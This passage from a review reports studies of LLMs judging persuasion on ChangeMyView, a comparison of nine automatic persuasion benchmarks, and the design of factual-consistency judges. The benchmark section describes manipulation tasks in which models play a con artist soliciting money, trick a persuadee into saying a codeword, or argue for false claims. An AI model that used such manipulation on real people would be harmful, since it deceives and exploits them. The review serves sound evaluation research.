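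*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) can examine this problem because some of its explanations come from a model with no truthful information about the user's preferences or the recommender's method. People and language models rate the explanations on five-point scales. Participants also report whether they intend to follow the recommendation, which separates explanations that people like from those they would act on.

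### Predicting who changed their mind

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their mind award a delta (Δ) to the reply that persuaded them. Deltas therefore record whether a particular text changed a particular person's mind, outside a laboratory.

In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) built 3,016 matched pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair responded to the same post, but only one earned a delta. They left out deltas that came only after further discussion. Eight models played the part of the poster. They saw the original post with one reply at a time and answered yes or no to whether the reply had changed their view.

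The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Exactly half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% however often a model answers yes, and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus 1. The models were therefore right about 54% to 59% of the time.

The models had similar total error rates but made different kinds of errors. GLM-4.7 missed about 62% of the successful replies. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite missed only 16% of them but also accepted 75% of the unsuccessful ones. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became harder to persuade. This small change in the instructions moved Gemini from one of the easiest models to persuade to one of the hardest. It then missed 76% of the successful replies, and its two sets of answers agreed on only 41%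 of all replies.

Random variation explains little of this, since seven of the eight models gave largely the same answers when the team repeated the experiment. The models also agreed with one another more than with people. Kappa between two models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, and even the lowest value was higher than any model's kappa with the posters.

#### Cues that people and models respond to

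Chen and colleagues used regressions to find which features of a reply were associated with persuasion. An odds ratio above 1 means replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade.

| Feature of the reply | Odds ratio for people | Odds ratio for models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Less vocabulary in common with the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
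| More assertive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| More use of "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

Length and links affected human and model judgements in similar ways, but replies that shared more words with the original post did better with models and worse with people. This suggests that people favour new content, although word overlap is only a rough guide to whether a reply contains a new idea.

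People were also more likely to be persuaded by assertive wording, whereas the models showed no significant response to it. This difference is less certain, because both odds ratios are close to 1 and a significant result for only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. Purely emotional replies also seemed much less persuasive to models than to people, persuading 42% of posters but only 24% of models on average. However, only about 60 replies, roughly 1% of the total, were purely emotional.

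#### How predictable a delta is

The low kappas may overstate how badly the models judge arguments, since deltas are noisy. Posters may concede a small point or be won over later by the same person, and some may never read a reply. The models also had no information about the poster beyond the post. Two models could agree perfectly on how convincing a text is and still fail to predict how a particular poster will respond. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias, and the opposite effects of shared vocabulary are better evidence.

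The study did not test people on the same task, so we don't know whether outsiders would do better than 59%. Elaraby and colleagues cite work by Rescala and colleagues in which GPT-4 recognised persuasive arguments in debates about as well as crowd workers. If people are equally poor at predicting deltas, the low kappas mainly reflect how hard the task is.

### A much higher figure from the same forum

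Han and colleagues published an apparently contradictory result two months earlier. They had DeepSeek-v3.2 score real ChangeMyView discussions from 1 to 9 for how far the poster's attitude had shifted. Its scores had an area under the curve of 0.96, so a randomly chosen successful discussion would score higher than an unsuccessful one about 96% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from the metric. The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't fall when a judge rates every reply too highly. Kappa depends on yes-or-no answers, and it does fall for such a judge. But this can't explain most of the gap, because the area under the curve for yes-or-no answers on balanced data equals the accuracy, so the models Chen and colleagues tested would score 0.54 to 0.59.

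The larger difference is in the models' input. *Ψ-Bench* gave the judge the whole discussion, including the poster's own replies, and instructed it to assess the effect from those replies. The judge had to recognise a concession, which is much easier than predicting one from the argument alone. If the text still contained the delta symbol, the task was even easier.

Another test by Han and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed the poster's final reply, had a simulated poster write a new one, and asked the judge to score the altered discussion. The area under the curve fell to 0.669 when the simulated poster had a persona based on the real poster's activity and writing style, and to 0.605 without a persona.

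These values can be converted to approximate kappas by assuming that the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, that half the discussions succeeded, and that the judge uses the best cut-off.

| What the model read | Area under the curve | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion, with the poster's real replies | 0.960 | about 0.78 |
| The discussion with a simulated final reply, with persona | 0.669 | about 0.24 |
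| The discussion with a simulated final reply, no persona | 0.605 | about 0.15 |
| The post and one reply (Chen and colleagues) | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

Without the real final reply or a persona, the result falls within the range that Chen and colleagues found, so the two studies agree fairly well when the task is similar.

In *Ψ-Bench*, the judge also rated the quality of the persuader's arguments and how well they suited the poster. These ratings predicted deltas with areas of 0.766 and 0.750, but they may not show that a judge can predict persuasion from the arguments alone. The judge gave all three scores after reading the same discussion, so a visible concession could have raised these ratings. The judge was told only not to make the outcome the "primary basis" for them. The successful and unsuccessful discussions also did not have to come from the same post, so differences in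 topic or in the poster's openness may also have contributed to the results.

### Opinions of an argument and changes of mind

Matching people's opinions of an argument is easier than predicting whose mind it will change. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.62 on opinions about rationales, while the best model on ChangeMyView reached 0.178. These studies used different texts and models, so the exact gap means little, but Dementaviciute and colleagues report a similar pattern in the wider literature, where checks against people have found strong agreement for methods that score arguments and mixed agreement for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

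One reason is that what people think of an argument depends mostly on its text, which the model is given. Whether they change their minds also depends on what they already believed, what they had heard before, and whether they were willing to admit being wrong. Giving the simulated poster a persona helped only modestly in *Ψ-Bench*.

Another reason is that the opinion studies usually combined several people's answers, whereas a delta records one person's reaction. Han and colleagues found a similar contrast between averages and individuals when five people, and then a simulated version of each, debated a model. The judge's average score for persuasive effect was 4.94 out of 9 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, but the correlation across the 50 pairs of conversations was only 0.45. Simulated readers may therefore be better at estimating a model's average persuasiveness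 than at predicting whom it will persuade.

The belief-change experiments already provide the data for a fairer test of automatic scorers. When many people have read the same explanation, researchers can test whether a scorer predicts its average effect rather than one reader's response. A scorer that did this well would be useful for choosing between explanations even if it could not predict individual deltas.

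## A comparison of nine automatic persuasion measures

Developers often report several persuasion tests together, as if they all measured one ability. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this assumption by running nine published methods on the same fifteen language models and comparing the rankings. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, a small 2024 model, to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

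The nine methods are only some of those that exist. Dementaviciute's earlier review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026), counts 30 automatic methods in 27 papers. The comparison excludes methods without public code, methods that needed extensive changes to run, and tournaments in which a model's score depends on its opponents.

### The nine tasks

| Method | What the model must do | Who or what scores it | What the score means |
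|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | The persuadee, by questionnaire | Change in intention, −6 to +6 |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim on a social or political issue | The persuadee, by rating its own support | Share of the possible change in support, −1 to 1 |
| Rationale | Justify recommending one of two arguments | LLM judge | Win rate against a rationale by an old GPT-4 |
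| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Model trained on human choices | How much more persuasive the rewrite is than the original |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | LLM judge | Effectiveness of the attempt, 0 to 1 |
| False Claim | Write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer | The persuadee's own answer | Share of paragraphs after which the persuadee gives the false answer |
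| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | A rule that looks for a donation | Average donation out of $100 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword without noticing | A rule and an LLM judge | Share of games won |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate with two other models | The other models' answers | Change in the share that choose the wrong answer, −1 to 1 |

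The first five tasks call for rational persuasion and the last four for manipulation. Benign Request is a borderline case because its prompt lists fifteen manipulative strategies but doesn't require the model to use any.

GPT-4.1-mini played every persuadee, and GPT-4o was the judge wherever a method needed one. In the original versions of Reduce Meat, False Claim and Mislead Debate, each model had to persuade copies of itself, so a model that was both persuasive and hard to persuade could get a low score. Using the same persuadee for every model removes this problem.

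### Convergent validity and measurement noise

There is no gold standard for persuasiveness, so the team could only check whether the methods agree, not which one is right. If all nine measure the same ability, they should at least rank the models similarly.

Psychologists call this kind of agreement *convergent validity*. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes validity as agreement between two very different ways of measuring the same trait, and reliability as agreement between two very similar ways.

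Disagreement is more informative here than agreement. Reliable methods that disagree can't all be measuring the same thing, whereas methods that agree may just share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. But disagreement doesn't mean that any of the methods is bad. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models differently. It warns that the concept may have several dimensions. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, combines five indicators that need not correlate with one another.

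Rankings can also disagree because the scores are noisy. To measure the noise, the team calculated each method's *split-half reliability*. It divided the method's items at random into two halves, scored every model on each half and correlated the two sets of scores, repeating this for 100 random splits. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so a standard formula converts the correlation *h* between the halves into the reliability *r* of the full test:

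$$r = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

Halves that correlate at 0.70, for example, give a reliability of 1.40 / 1.70 = 0.82.

A second formula estimates how well two methods *a* and *b* would agree without noise, given their observed correlation *ρ*:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a\, r_b}}$$

Reduce Meat has a reliability of 0.82 and Benign Request 0.90. The square root of 0.82 × 0.90 is 0.86, the highest correlation expected between the two methods if they measured exactly the same thing. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 for unreliability would give 0.25 / 0.86 = 0.29. The team instead used the low end of each method's reliability interval (0.72 and 0.87 here), which makes the correction larger and would give 0.32. It compared the corrected values with 0.7, a common reference value for convergent validity.

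### Weak agreement between reliable methods

Eight of the nine methods were reliable, with reliabilities from 0.82 to 0.99. But the average rank correlation between methods was only 0.25, or 0.29 after correction for noise, and no two methods correlated above 0.73. Seven different models ranked first on at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two methods and last on another. The average correlation is uncertain because there were only fifteen models, but even the upper end of its interval, 0.00 to 0.50, is well below 0.7.

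The ninth method, Mislead Debate, had a reliability of 0.74. The team had limited each debate message to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), a tighter limit than in the original study. Removing the limit raised reliability to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.21. Changing this one setting therefore altered the ranking about as much as switching to a different method would have. The team adapted the other eight methods too, so the weak agreement between methods is a finding about the adapted versions, not the originals.

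The choice of persuadee may also matter. Reduce Meat uses two personas, one easy and one hard to persuade, and their rankings of the models correlated at −0.30. With fifteen models, this correlation is not clearly different from zero, but it gives no evidence that the rankings agree. A method can therefore be reliable overall even if its ranking does not hold for a different persuadee.

Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model as the persuadee changed the rankings less, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 on the two methods tested. A second judge reproduced the Rationale and MakeMeSay rankings almost exactly (at least 0.97) but matched the Benign Request ranking less well (0.73). None of these checks involved people, and human verdicts were available only for Rationale, where GPT-4o had matched them fairly well.

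#### The strongest models

The limited agreement between methods came mainly from the weaker models, since most methods ranked the smallest ones near the bottom. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models the team ran on its own computers and 0.00 among the five it called frontier models. Safety rules focus mainly on the most capable models, so a complete lack of agreement about those models would be a serious problem.

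However, the 0.00 is a rough estimate. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* that benchmarks generally agree less about models of similar strength, and they recommend comparing at least ten models. When two rankings are unrelated, the standard error of their correlation is 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. That is 0.27 for fifteen models and 0.5 for five. Averaging over many pairs of methods reduces this error less than averaging independent estimates would, because every pair ranks the same five models. The published interval of −0.16 to 0.19 includes uncertainty from the choice of test items but not from the choice of models.

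The five frontier models are also just the ones the team accessed through their providers. One of them, Mistral Medium 3.5, scored slightly below the 2024 model Llama 3.3 70B on the team's own capability tests. A single persuadee may be so easy to persuade that the strongest models all get similar scores. Agreement is probably lower for the strongest models, but five models are too few to establish how much lower.

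### Refusals and indirect refusals

Some models refuse to play a con artist or argue for a falsehood, and researchers have no common rule for scoring these refusals. Five of the seven academic studies behind the nine methods don't mention refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues gave a refusal a score of zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody.

When the team left out refused and empty attempts instead, the average correlation between the reliable methods rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the increase came from leaving out Claude Fable 5.1 on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B almost always refused. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on which models and tasks they included.

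Models can also decline without saying so, by correcting a false claim instead of supporting it. On False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of its paragraphs but almost never refused outright. The fifteen models refused or corrected the claim in 12% to 84% of their paragraphs. Models that did so more often scored lower, with a correlation of −0.81, so the False Claim ranking largely reflects how often each model did the task.

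### Ability and willingness to persuade

A score that counts refusals as zero is roughly the product of two quantities:

$$\text{score} = w \times a$$

Here *w* is willingness, the share of attempts in which the model does what the task asks, and *a* is ability, its average success in those attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol supported the false claim in about 36% of its paragraphs, and 91% of those succeeded. If its corrections never led the persuadee to the false answer, its score would be 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and had the median success rate of 63% would score 55%, even though it is much less persuasive when it tries.

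Dementaviciute and colleagues then rescored False Claim using only the paragraphs that supported the false answer. Its average correlation with the other reliable methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38, and the models that declined most often now appeared the most persuasive.

That reversal is good evidence that the original score mixed ability with willingness, but the new ranking doesn't measure ability alone either. A model that declines to argue for most claims may accept only those whose falsehood is hard to spot, and these are probably also the easiest to make a persuadee believe. The same model, GPT-4.1-mini, also decided which paragraphs supported the claim and played the persuadee, so it may have kept the paragraphs most likely to convince it. A fairer comparison would use only claims that every model had argued for, but such claims don't always exist. MakeMePay, for example, had no episode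 that all fifteen models had attempted.

#### Persuading without being told to

All nine methods prompt the model to persuade, so none measures how often it would do so unprompted. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring this by comparing two sets of instructions. One told the model to use specific manipulative cues. The other gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone, so any manipulative cues it used were less directly prompted.

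*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) instructs models to persuade and scores whether they try, regardless of whether they succeed. An attempt is any text with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. The paper sorts replies on 600 topics, from harmless facts to violent crime, into attempts, refusals and replies that are neither. The third category would include many of the corrections that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, which a list of refusal phrases would miss.

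Willingness may not be a single trait either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how often they manipulated others in five settings, including bargaining and sales, when the prompt permitted it. The average correlation between settings was 0.055. Six models are even fewer than Perlitz and colleagues recommend. In one setting, a debate, the measure was how often a model shifted the jurors' beliefs, which depends on ability as well as willingness. This may help explain why the debate ranking correlated negatively with the rankings for sales (−0.54) and for a game about sharing resources (−0.60).

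### Task type and general capability

The five rational-persuasion methods agreed with one another at 0.56 on average. The three reliable manipulation methods showed almost no agreement with each other (0.03) or with the rational ones (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked among the top two models on four of the five rational methods and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation methods.

This division by task type is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The team tried eighteen ways of grouping the eight methods, and with that many attempts some grouping will probably look good by chance. The *p*-value for task type was 0.036 before correction for the number of groupings and 0.39 after. No other grouping was significant after correction either.

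The task seemed to affect agreement between methods more than the kind of scorer did. Agreement was 0.14 between methods with the same kind of scorer and 0.28 between methods with different kinds. In a larger set of benchmarks, however, Desai and colleagues found that sharing an LLM judge predicted similar rankings better than measuring the same concept did. Eight methods are too few to rule out a similar effect for persuasion.

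The rational methods' scores agree partly because they all reflect how capable the models are. The team measured general capability with two standard tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and the other of following instructions.

| Method | Correlation with capability | Correlation with the other methods' average ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Rationale | 0.65 | 0.85 |
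| Reduce Meat | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Rewrite Text | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| MakeMeSay | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Benign Request | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MakeMePay | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| False Claim | −0.57 | −0.37 |

If capability were all that Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat had in common, their rankings would correlate at about 0.57, the product of their correlations with capability (0.90 and 0.63). The observed correlation was 0.56, so the two methods show no agreement beyond capability. For False Claim and Reduce Meat, the same calculation gives −0.57 × 0.63 = −0.36, but the observed correlation was −0.11, so these two agree more than capability alone would suggest. Across all the reliable methods, controlling for capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15.

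A valid persuasion test can correlate with capability, since a model has to understand a topic to argue about it well. But the correlation makes it hard to know what the test adds to a capability test. Campbell and Fiske argued that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with tests of something else. Subjective Opinion comes close to this, because its ranking is more similar to the capability ranking than to the ranking from any other persuasion method.

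### Reporting one score for an explanation generator

Of the nine tasks, Rationale is the closest to writing an explanation, and its ranking agreed best with the average of the others. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who can run only one test of how well a model argues for a sound verdict. But it would be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when told to explain a wrong verdict.

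Suppose a developer asks two models to explain why the claim "the drug halves heart attacks" is true. The first argues confidently for the claim, and the second replies that heart attacks fell by only 20%. The first model would score higher on a measure based on how many readers believe the claim afterwards, so selecting models by that score would favour models that mislead readers.

A developer can avoid this by reporting how often each model argued for the verdict it was given, separately from how persuasive it was when it did. The report should also state the exact task and how refusals were scored, and give capability scores for the same models. If one model beats another on persuasiveness by about as much as it does on capability, the persuasion test has added little information. The order of two frontier models could easily change with a different task, so the developer should test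 them on the kind of explanation they will have to write.

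## How automated factual-consistency judges work

A factual-consistency judge checks an explanation's facts, which none of the persuasion measures do. It compares the explanation with a source and returns a label or a score for how well the source supports it.

Researchers introduced all the main designs before 2025. Some are now mostly history, while others survive as parts of newer systems.

### Word overlap and embedding similarity

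The oldest measures, such as ROUGE from 2004, count how many of a text's words also appear in a reference text, and stricter versions count runs of two or more words. Suppose the trial report contains the sentence "Heart attacks occurred in 50 control patients and 40 treated patients". Each score below is the share of a candidate's words, or pairs of neighbouring words, that also occur in that sentence.

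| Candidate sentence | Single words | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks fell by 20% (true) | 2/5 = 0.40 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Heart attacks occurred in 40 control patients and 50 treated patients (false) | 11/11 = 1.00 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The false sentence scores higher on both measures because it copies the report's wording and only swaps the numbers.

Embedding similarity replaces the words with vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

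$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Comparing sentences by their vectors gives credit for paraphrases, so "myocardial infarctions" can match "heart attacks". But swapping two numbers in a sentence may barely change its vector, because the topic stays the same.

Both measures are better at detecting whether two texts share a topic than whether one supports the other. Many such measures also need a reference answer for comparison. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) rejected the overlap measure METEOR because a system in everyday use has no reference answer for each new explanation. Newer judges still use embeddings to find the passages of a long source that a checker should read.

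### Entailment with the source as premise

To check an explanation with an entailment model, the judge uses the source as the premise (the text taken as given) and each sentence of the explanation as a hypothesis (the text that may follow from it). The model then assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. In the drug example, it should label the sentence about the withdrawal neutral and "Both groups had 50 heart attacks" a contradiction. Many judges count only entailment as support, so both sentences fail.

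Early entailment models learned from pairs of short texts and coped badly with whole articles. SummaC, from 2022, reduced this mismatch by working at the level of sentences, as Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* Its simplest version compares every source sentence *s*ᵢ with every sentence *e*ⱼ of the text, keeps the best match for each *e*ⱼ, and averages over the *n* sentences of the text:

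$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \; P(\text{entailment} \mid s_i, e_j)$$

Keeping only the best match can fail when the support for a claim is spread across several sentences. If the report gives the 50 heart attacks in one sentence and the 40 in another, neither sentence alone entails a 20% fall.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) still uses this design, with a language model splitting an answer into sentences and an entailment model checking them. This combination was cheaper than methods built on the proprietary GPT-4o-mini and still detected deliberately introduced errors well.

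### Generating and answering questions

Around 2020, researchers tried turning the check into a reading test. Methods such as FEQA and QAGS work in three steps:

1. Pick a detail in the explanation, such as "4,000", and write a question that it answers: "How many patients did the trial enrol?"
2. Have a question-answering model answer the same question from the source.
3. Compare the two answers and average the matches over all the questions.

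For the withdrawal, the question might be "What did the maker later do with the drug?" The report doesn't contain an answer, so the check fails, as it should. A person can also read the questions to see where the problem is.

However, each step can introduce an error. The model may output "from 50 to 40" when asked how far heart attacks fell, and a simple comparison would not match that with "20%". The method also checks only the details its questions cover, so it would miss the withdrawal if no question was about it.

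Question-based judges are now largely out of use. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists standings for LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checking claims against documents, and none of the six published systems with the highest averages is question-based. The name QAGS is still used for a set of labelled summaries on which researchers test newer judges.

### Splitting a text into claims

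A sentence can be partly right, which makes a single label for it hard to assign. *FActScore* (2023) therefore splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each fact against a knowledge source *C*. If *A* is the set of atomic facts in a text *y*, the score is the share that the source supports:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\left[C \models a\right]$$

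A strict score is 1 if the source supports every fact and 0 if any fact lacks support, which reverses the values of the consistency indicator defined earlier.

The drug explanation splits into three claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the trial report | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 4,000 patients | Stated | 1 |
| Heart attacks fell by 20% | Follows from 50 and 40 | 1 |
| The maker later withdrew the drug | None | 0 |

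The average is 2/3, or 0.67, and the strict score is 0.

#### Choosing between the average and the strict score

The average depends on how finely the splitter divides the text. If it divides the last sentence into "the maker withdrew the drug" and "the withdrawal came after the trial", the average drops to 2/4 = 0.50. If the model instead adds two accurate sentences about the size of each group, the average rises to 4/5 = 0.80, even though the invented withdrawal is still there. The strict score is 0 in every case.

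*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists equal weight for every fact among its assumptions. This assumption suits explanations poorly, because a single claim often accounts for most of an explanation's persuasive effect. A reader who would ignore a wrong enrolment figure might reject the drug because of the withdrawal.

The strict score also has a weakness, because it magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, independently of one another, an explanation with three claims, all supported, fails 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of the time, and one with 30 supported claims fails 79% of the time. The average score would drop only to about 0.95 in both cases.

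Neither score penalises omissions. *FActScore* measures precision (how much of the text has support) but not recall (how much of the relevant information the text includes), so a model can raise its score by writing less.

#### Errors at each step

With the trial report as the source, the correct average for the drug explanation is 0.67. An error at any step can change it:

| Step | What goes wrong | Average |
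|---|---|---|
| Splitting | "The drug" no longer has a name attached, and a search finds the withdrawal of a different drug | 1.00 |
| Retrieval | The search misses the passage with the heart attack counts | 0.33 |
| Checking | The checker finds no "20%" in the report and rejects the claim | 0.33 |

SAFE, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, tries to prevent the first of these errors by rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone. This helps only if the model fills in the right name. SAFE then discards claims irrelevant to the question and runs several Google searches for each remaining claim.

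Inferences are difficult even without arithmetic. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a broadcast in which one speaker predicts that airlines will blame weather and labour problems and say both are outside their control. Another speaker accepts this excuse for the weather but not for labour. A model's summary said that experts disagree with the airlines on both. The summary splits into four claims, and the only unsupported one is that experts reject the excuse about the weather. A checker has to combine what the two speakers said to detect this error.

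A true claim that is absent from the source text can score differently depending on which knowledge source a method checks it against. If the maker had announced a real withdrawal online, the explanation would still score 0.67 against the trial report, but SAFE could find the announcement and score the explanation 1.00. *FActScore* defines its score relative to a chosen knowledge source.

### Small trained checkers

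Checking claims one at a time takes a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* calculates that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 model calls. Trained checkers reduce this computation by using a much smaller model, which can often judge a whole sentence at once.

AlignScore, from 2023, recast examples from several language tasks, including entailment, paraphrase and question answering, as the single question of whether one text supports another. It trained a model of a few hundred million parameters on them. MiniCheck's developers argued that such checkers still overlooked individual facts within a sentence and struggled to combine information from several sentences. They created training data to teach both skills. Applied to the drug example, one of their two procedures would work like this:

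1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts, such as "heart attacks fell by 20%".
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The control group had 50 heart attacks" and "The treated group, which was the same size, had 40".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the information from both sentences. The claim and this document become a "supported" example.
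4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences. If a further check confirms that the remaining information does not imply the fact, this becomes an "unsupported" example.

Since the two documents are so similar, the checker can't learn to rely on shared vocabulary. The other procedure starts from real documents and removes their sentences one by one. The training data combined 14,000 synthetic examples with 21,000 difficult ones from an existing entailment dataset. The best model trained on this data had 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost.

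The finished checker gives each pair of document and sentence a score, and a score above 0.5 means "supported". It puts contradictions and neutral cases together as "unsupported", so its output doesn't reveal whether the source denies a claim or never mentions it. When there are several documents, one that supports the sentence is enough. This rule has two consequences:

- If one document reports the 50 heart attacks and another the 40, no single document supports the 20% fall, so the checker should reject it.
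- If one document reports that the drug works and another that it doesn't, the checker can pass both statements.

MiniCheck is still close to the best systems on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark its developers created. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags, so guessing gives 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports an average of 77.4% for a larger, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The highest average published by 15 November 2026 was 79.5%.

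It does worse on specialised text. *FISCAL* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version on two sets of financial claims and measured accuracies of 69.2% and 58.6%. Further training on synthetic financial examples raised these to 75.6% and 62.6%.

AlignScore is also still used, sometimes for a different purpose. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses it to compare models' answers with short reference answers, and keeps the highest score when a question has several reference answers. Because the references are so short, AlignScore may penalise an answer that adds a true detail, as in the earlier example of Paris and the Seine.

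### LLM judges with a written criterion

To set up an LLM judge, the developer writes down what counts as an error, adds the source and the text, and asks for a verdict in a fixed format. Atasoy and colleagues used the same short prompt for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It defines a hallucination as "information that is not supported by the article" and asks for two things:

- a reason, which comes first so that it can guide the decision
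- the shortest exact passage that contains a hallucination, or "none"

For the drug explanation, a good judge would return "later withdrew the drug". The researchers then convert any answer other than "none" into the label "hallucinated". The prompt requires only the first hallucination the judge finds, so the score is strict, and an explanation with one invented fact gets the same label as one with five.

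The criterion doesn't specify, for example, whether the 20% fall counts as "supported" when the report gives only the two counts. Each model will apply its own rule unless the developer settles this, for example by adding that figures count as supported if they follow from the source by arithmetic.

When Zytek and colleagues built a judge from GPT-4o, they found that the details of the prompt mattered. Their first prompt simply asked how accurate a text was. The judge marked accurate texts as inaccurate if they left out some of the source's values, and it often missed statements that reversed the direction of an effect. The team had to address both cases explicitly in the prompt.

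#### Combining several judges

Newer systems often combine designs. GauntletScore, a commercial system that Hobbs and Hinson describe, splits a claim into parts and asks models from different providers closed questions about each part. It starts from even odds that the claim has support and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each answer, up to a limit. With invented numbers, two independent answers that each favour support by 4 to 1 would give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. If both answers rest on the same evidence, the system counts that evidence once, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

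GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. This prevents a single overly strict model from rejecting supported claims, but it also lets through more unsupported claims than the strictest model would alone. GauntletScore averaged 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, the same as the best single model. That model and the four other top entries on the leaderboard are "decision models", a type released in 2026 that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of generating text.

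General-purpose models also do well with a clear yes-or-no criterion. In *DocScope* (2026), five recent LLM judges each agreed with human labels for factual consistency, with kappa values from 0.77 to 0.88.

#### Judging without a source

Some methods look for unreliable claims without consulting a source. A self-consistency check, as Cherif (2026) defines it in *HalluScan*, has a model answer the same question several times and splits each answer into claims. For two answers with claim sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, the agreement is:

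$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

Invented details tend to vary from one answer to the next, so low agreement between answers is a warning sign. But a model that invents the same detail every time would pass, because this method measures how stable an answer is, which is only indirectly related to whether it is true.

Cherif tested six methods of scoring answers for hallucination, using answers by small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The best method, in which a model evaluated its own answer, had an area under the curve of only 0.688. Three methods, including an LLM judge, tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. These results may not apply to larger models, but they are a good reason to test a judge on labelled examples before using it.

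### Explanations of fact-checking verdicts

A summary only has to be consistent with its source, but an explanation of a verdict also has to be consistent with the verdict and, if it is presented as the model's reasoning, with that reasoning. An explanation can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, "Both groups had 50 heart attacks" is consistent with the verdict that the drug does not halve heart attacks, but it contradicts the trial report.

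In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) developed measures for some of these requirements. Their system, CLUE, explains why a model is uncertain about a claim given two or three pieces of evidence that may conflict. CLUE uses the model's attention, an internal measure of which words the model relates, to find pairs of phrases that seem to have influenced the verdict. Another model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then adds the three most important pairs to the prompt for the explanation. A second version also steers the model's attention towards those phrases as it writes.

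#### Label-explanation entailment

An entailment model measured how well each explanation fit the verdict. The premise was the explanation, and the hypothesis was a fixed sentence stating the language model's verdict, such as "The claim is refuted by the evidence". The score is the share of explanations that entail the hypothesis. For the three main language models in the study, the score ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 for explanations from an ordinary prompt and from 0.61 to 0.85 for those from CLUE.

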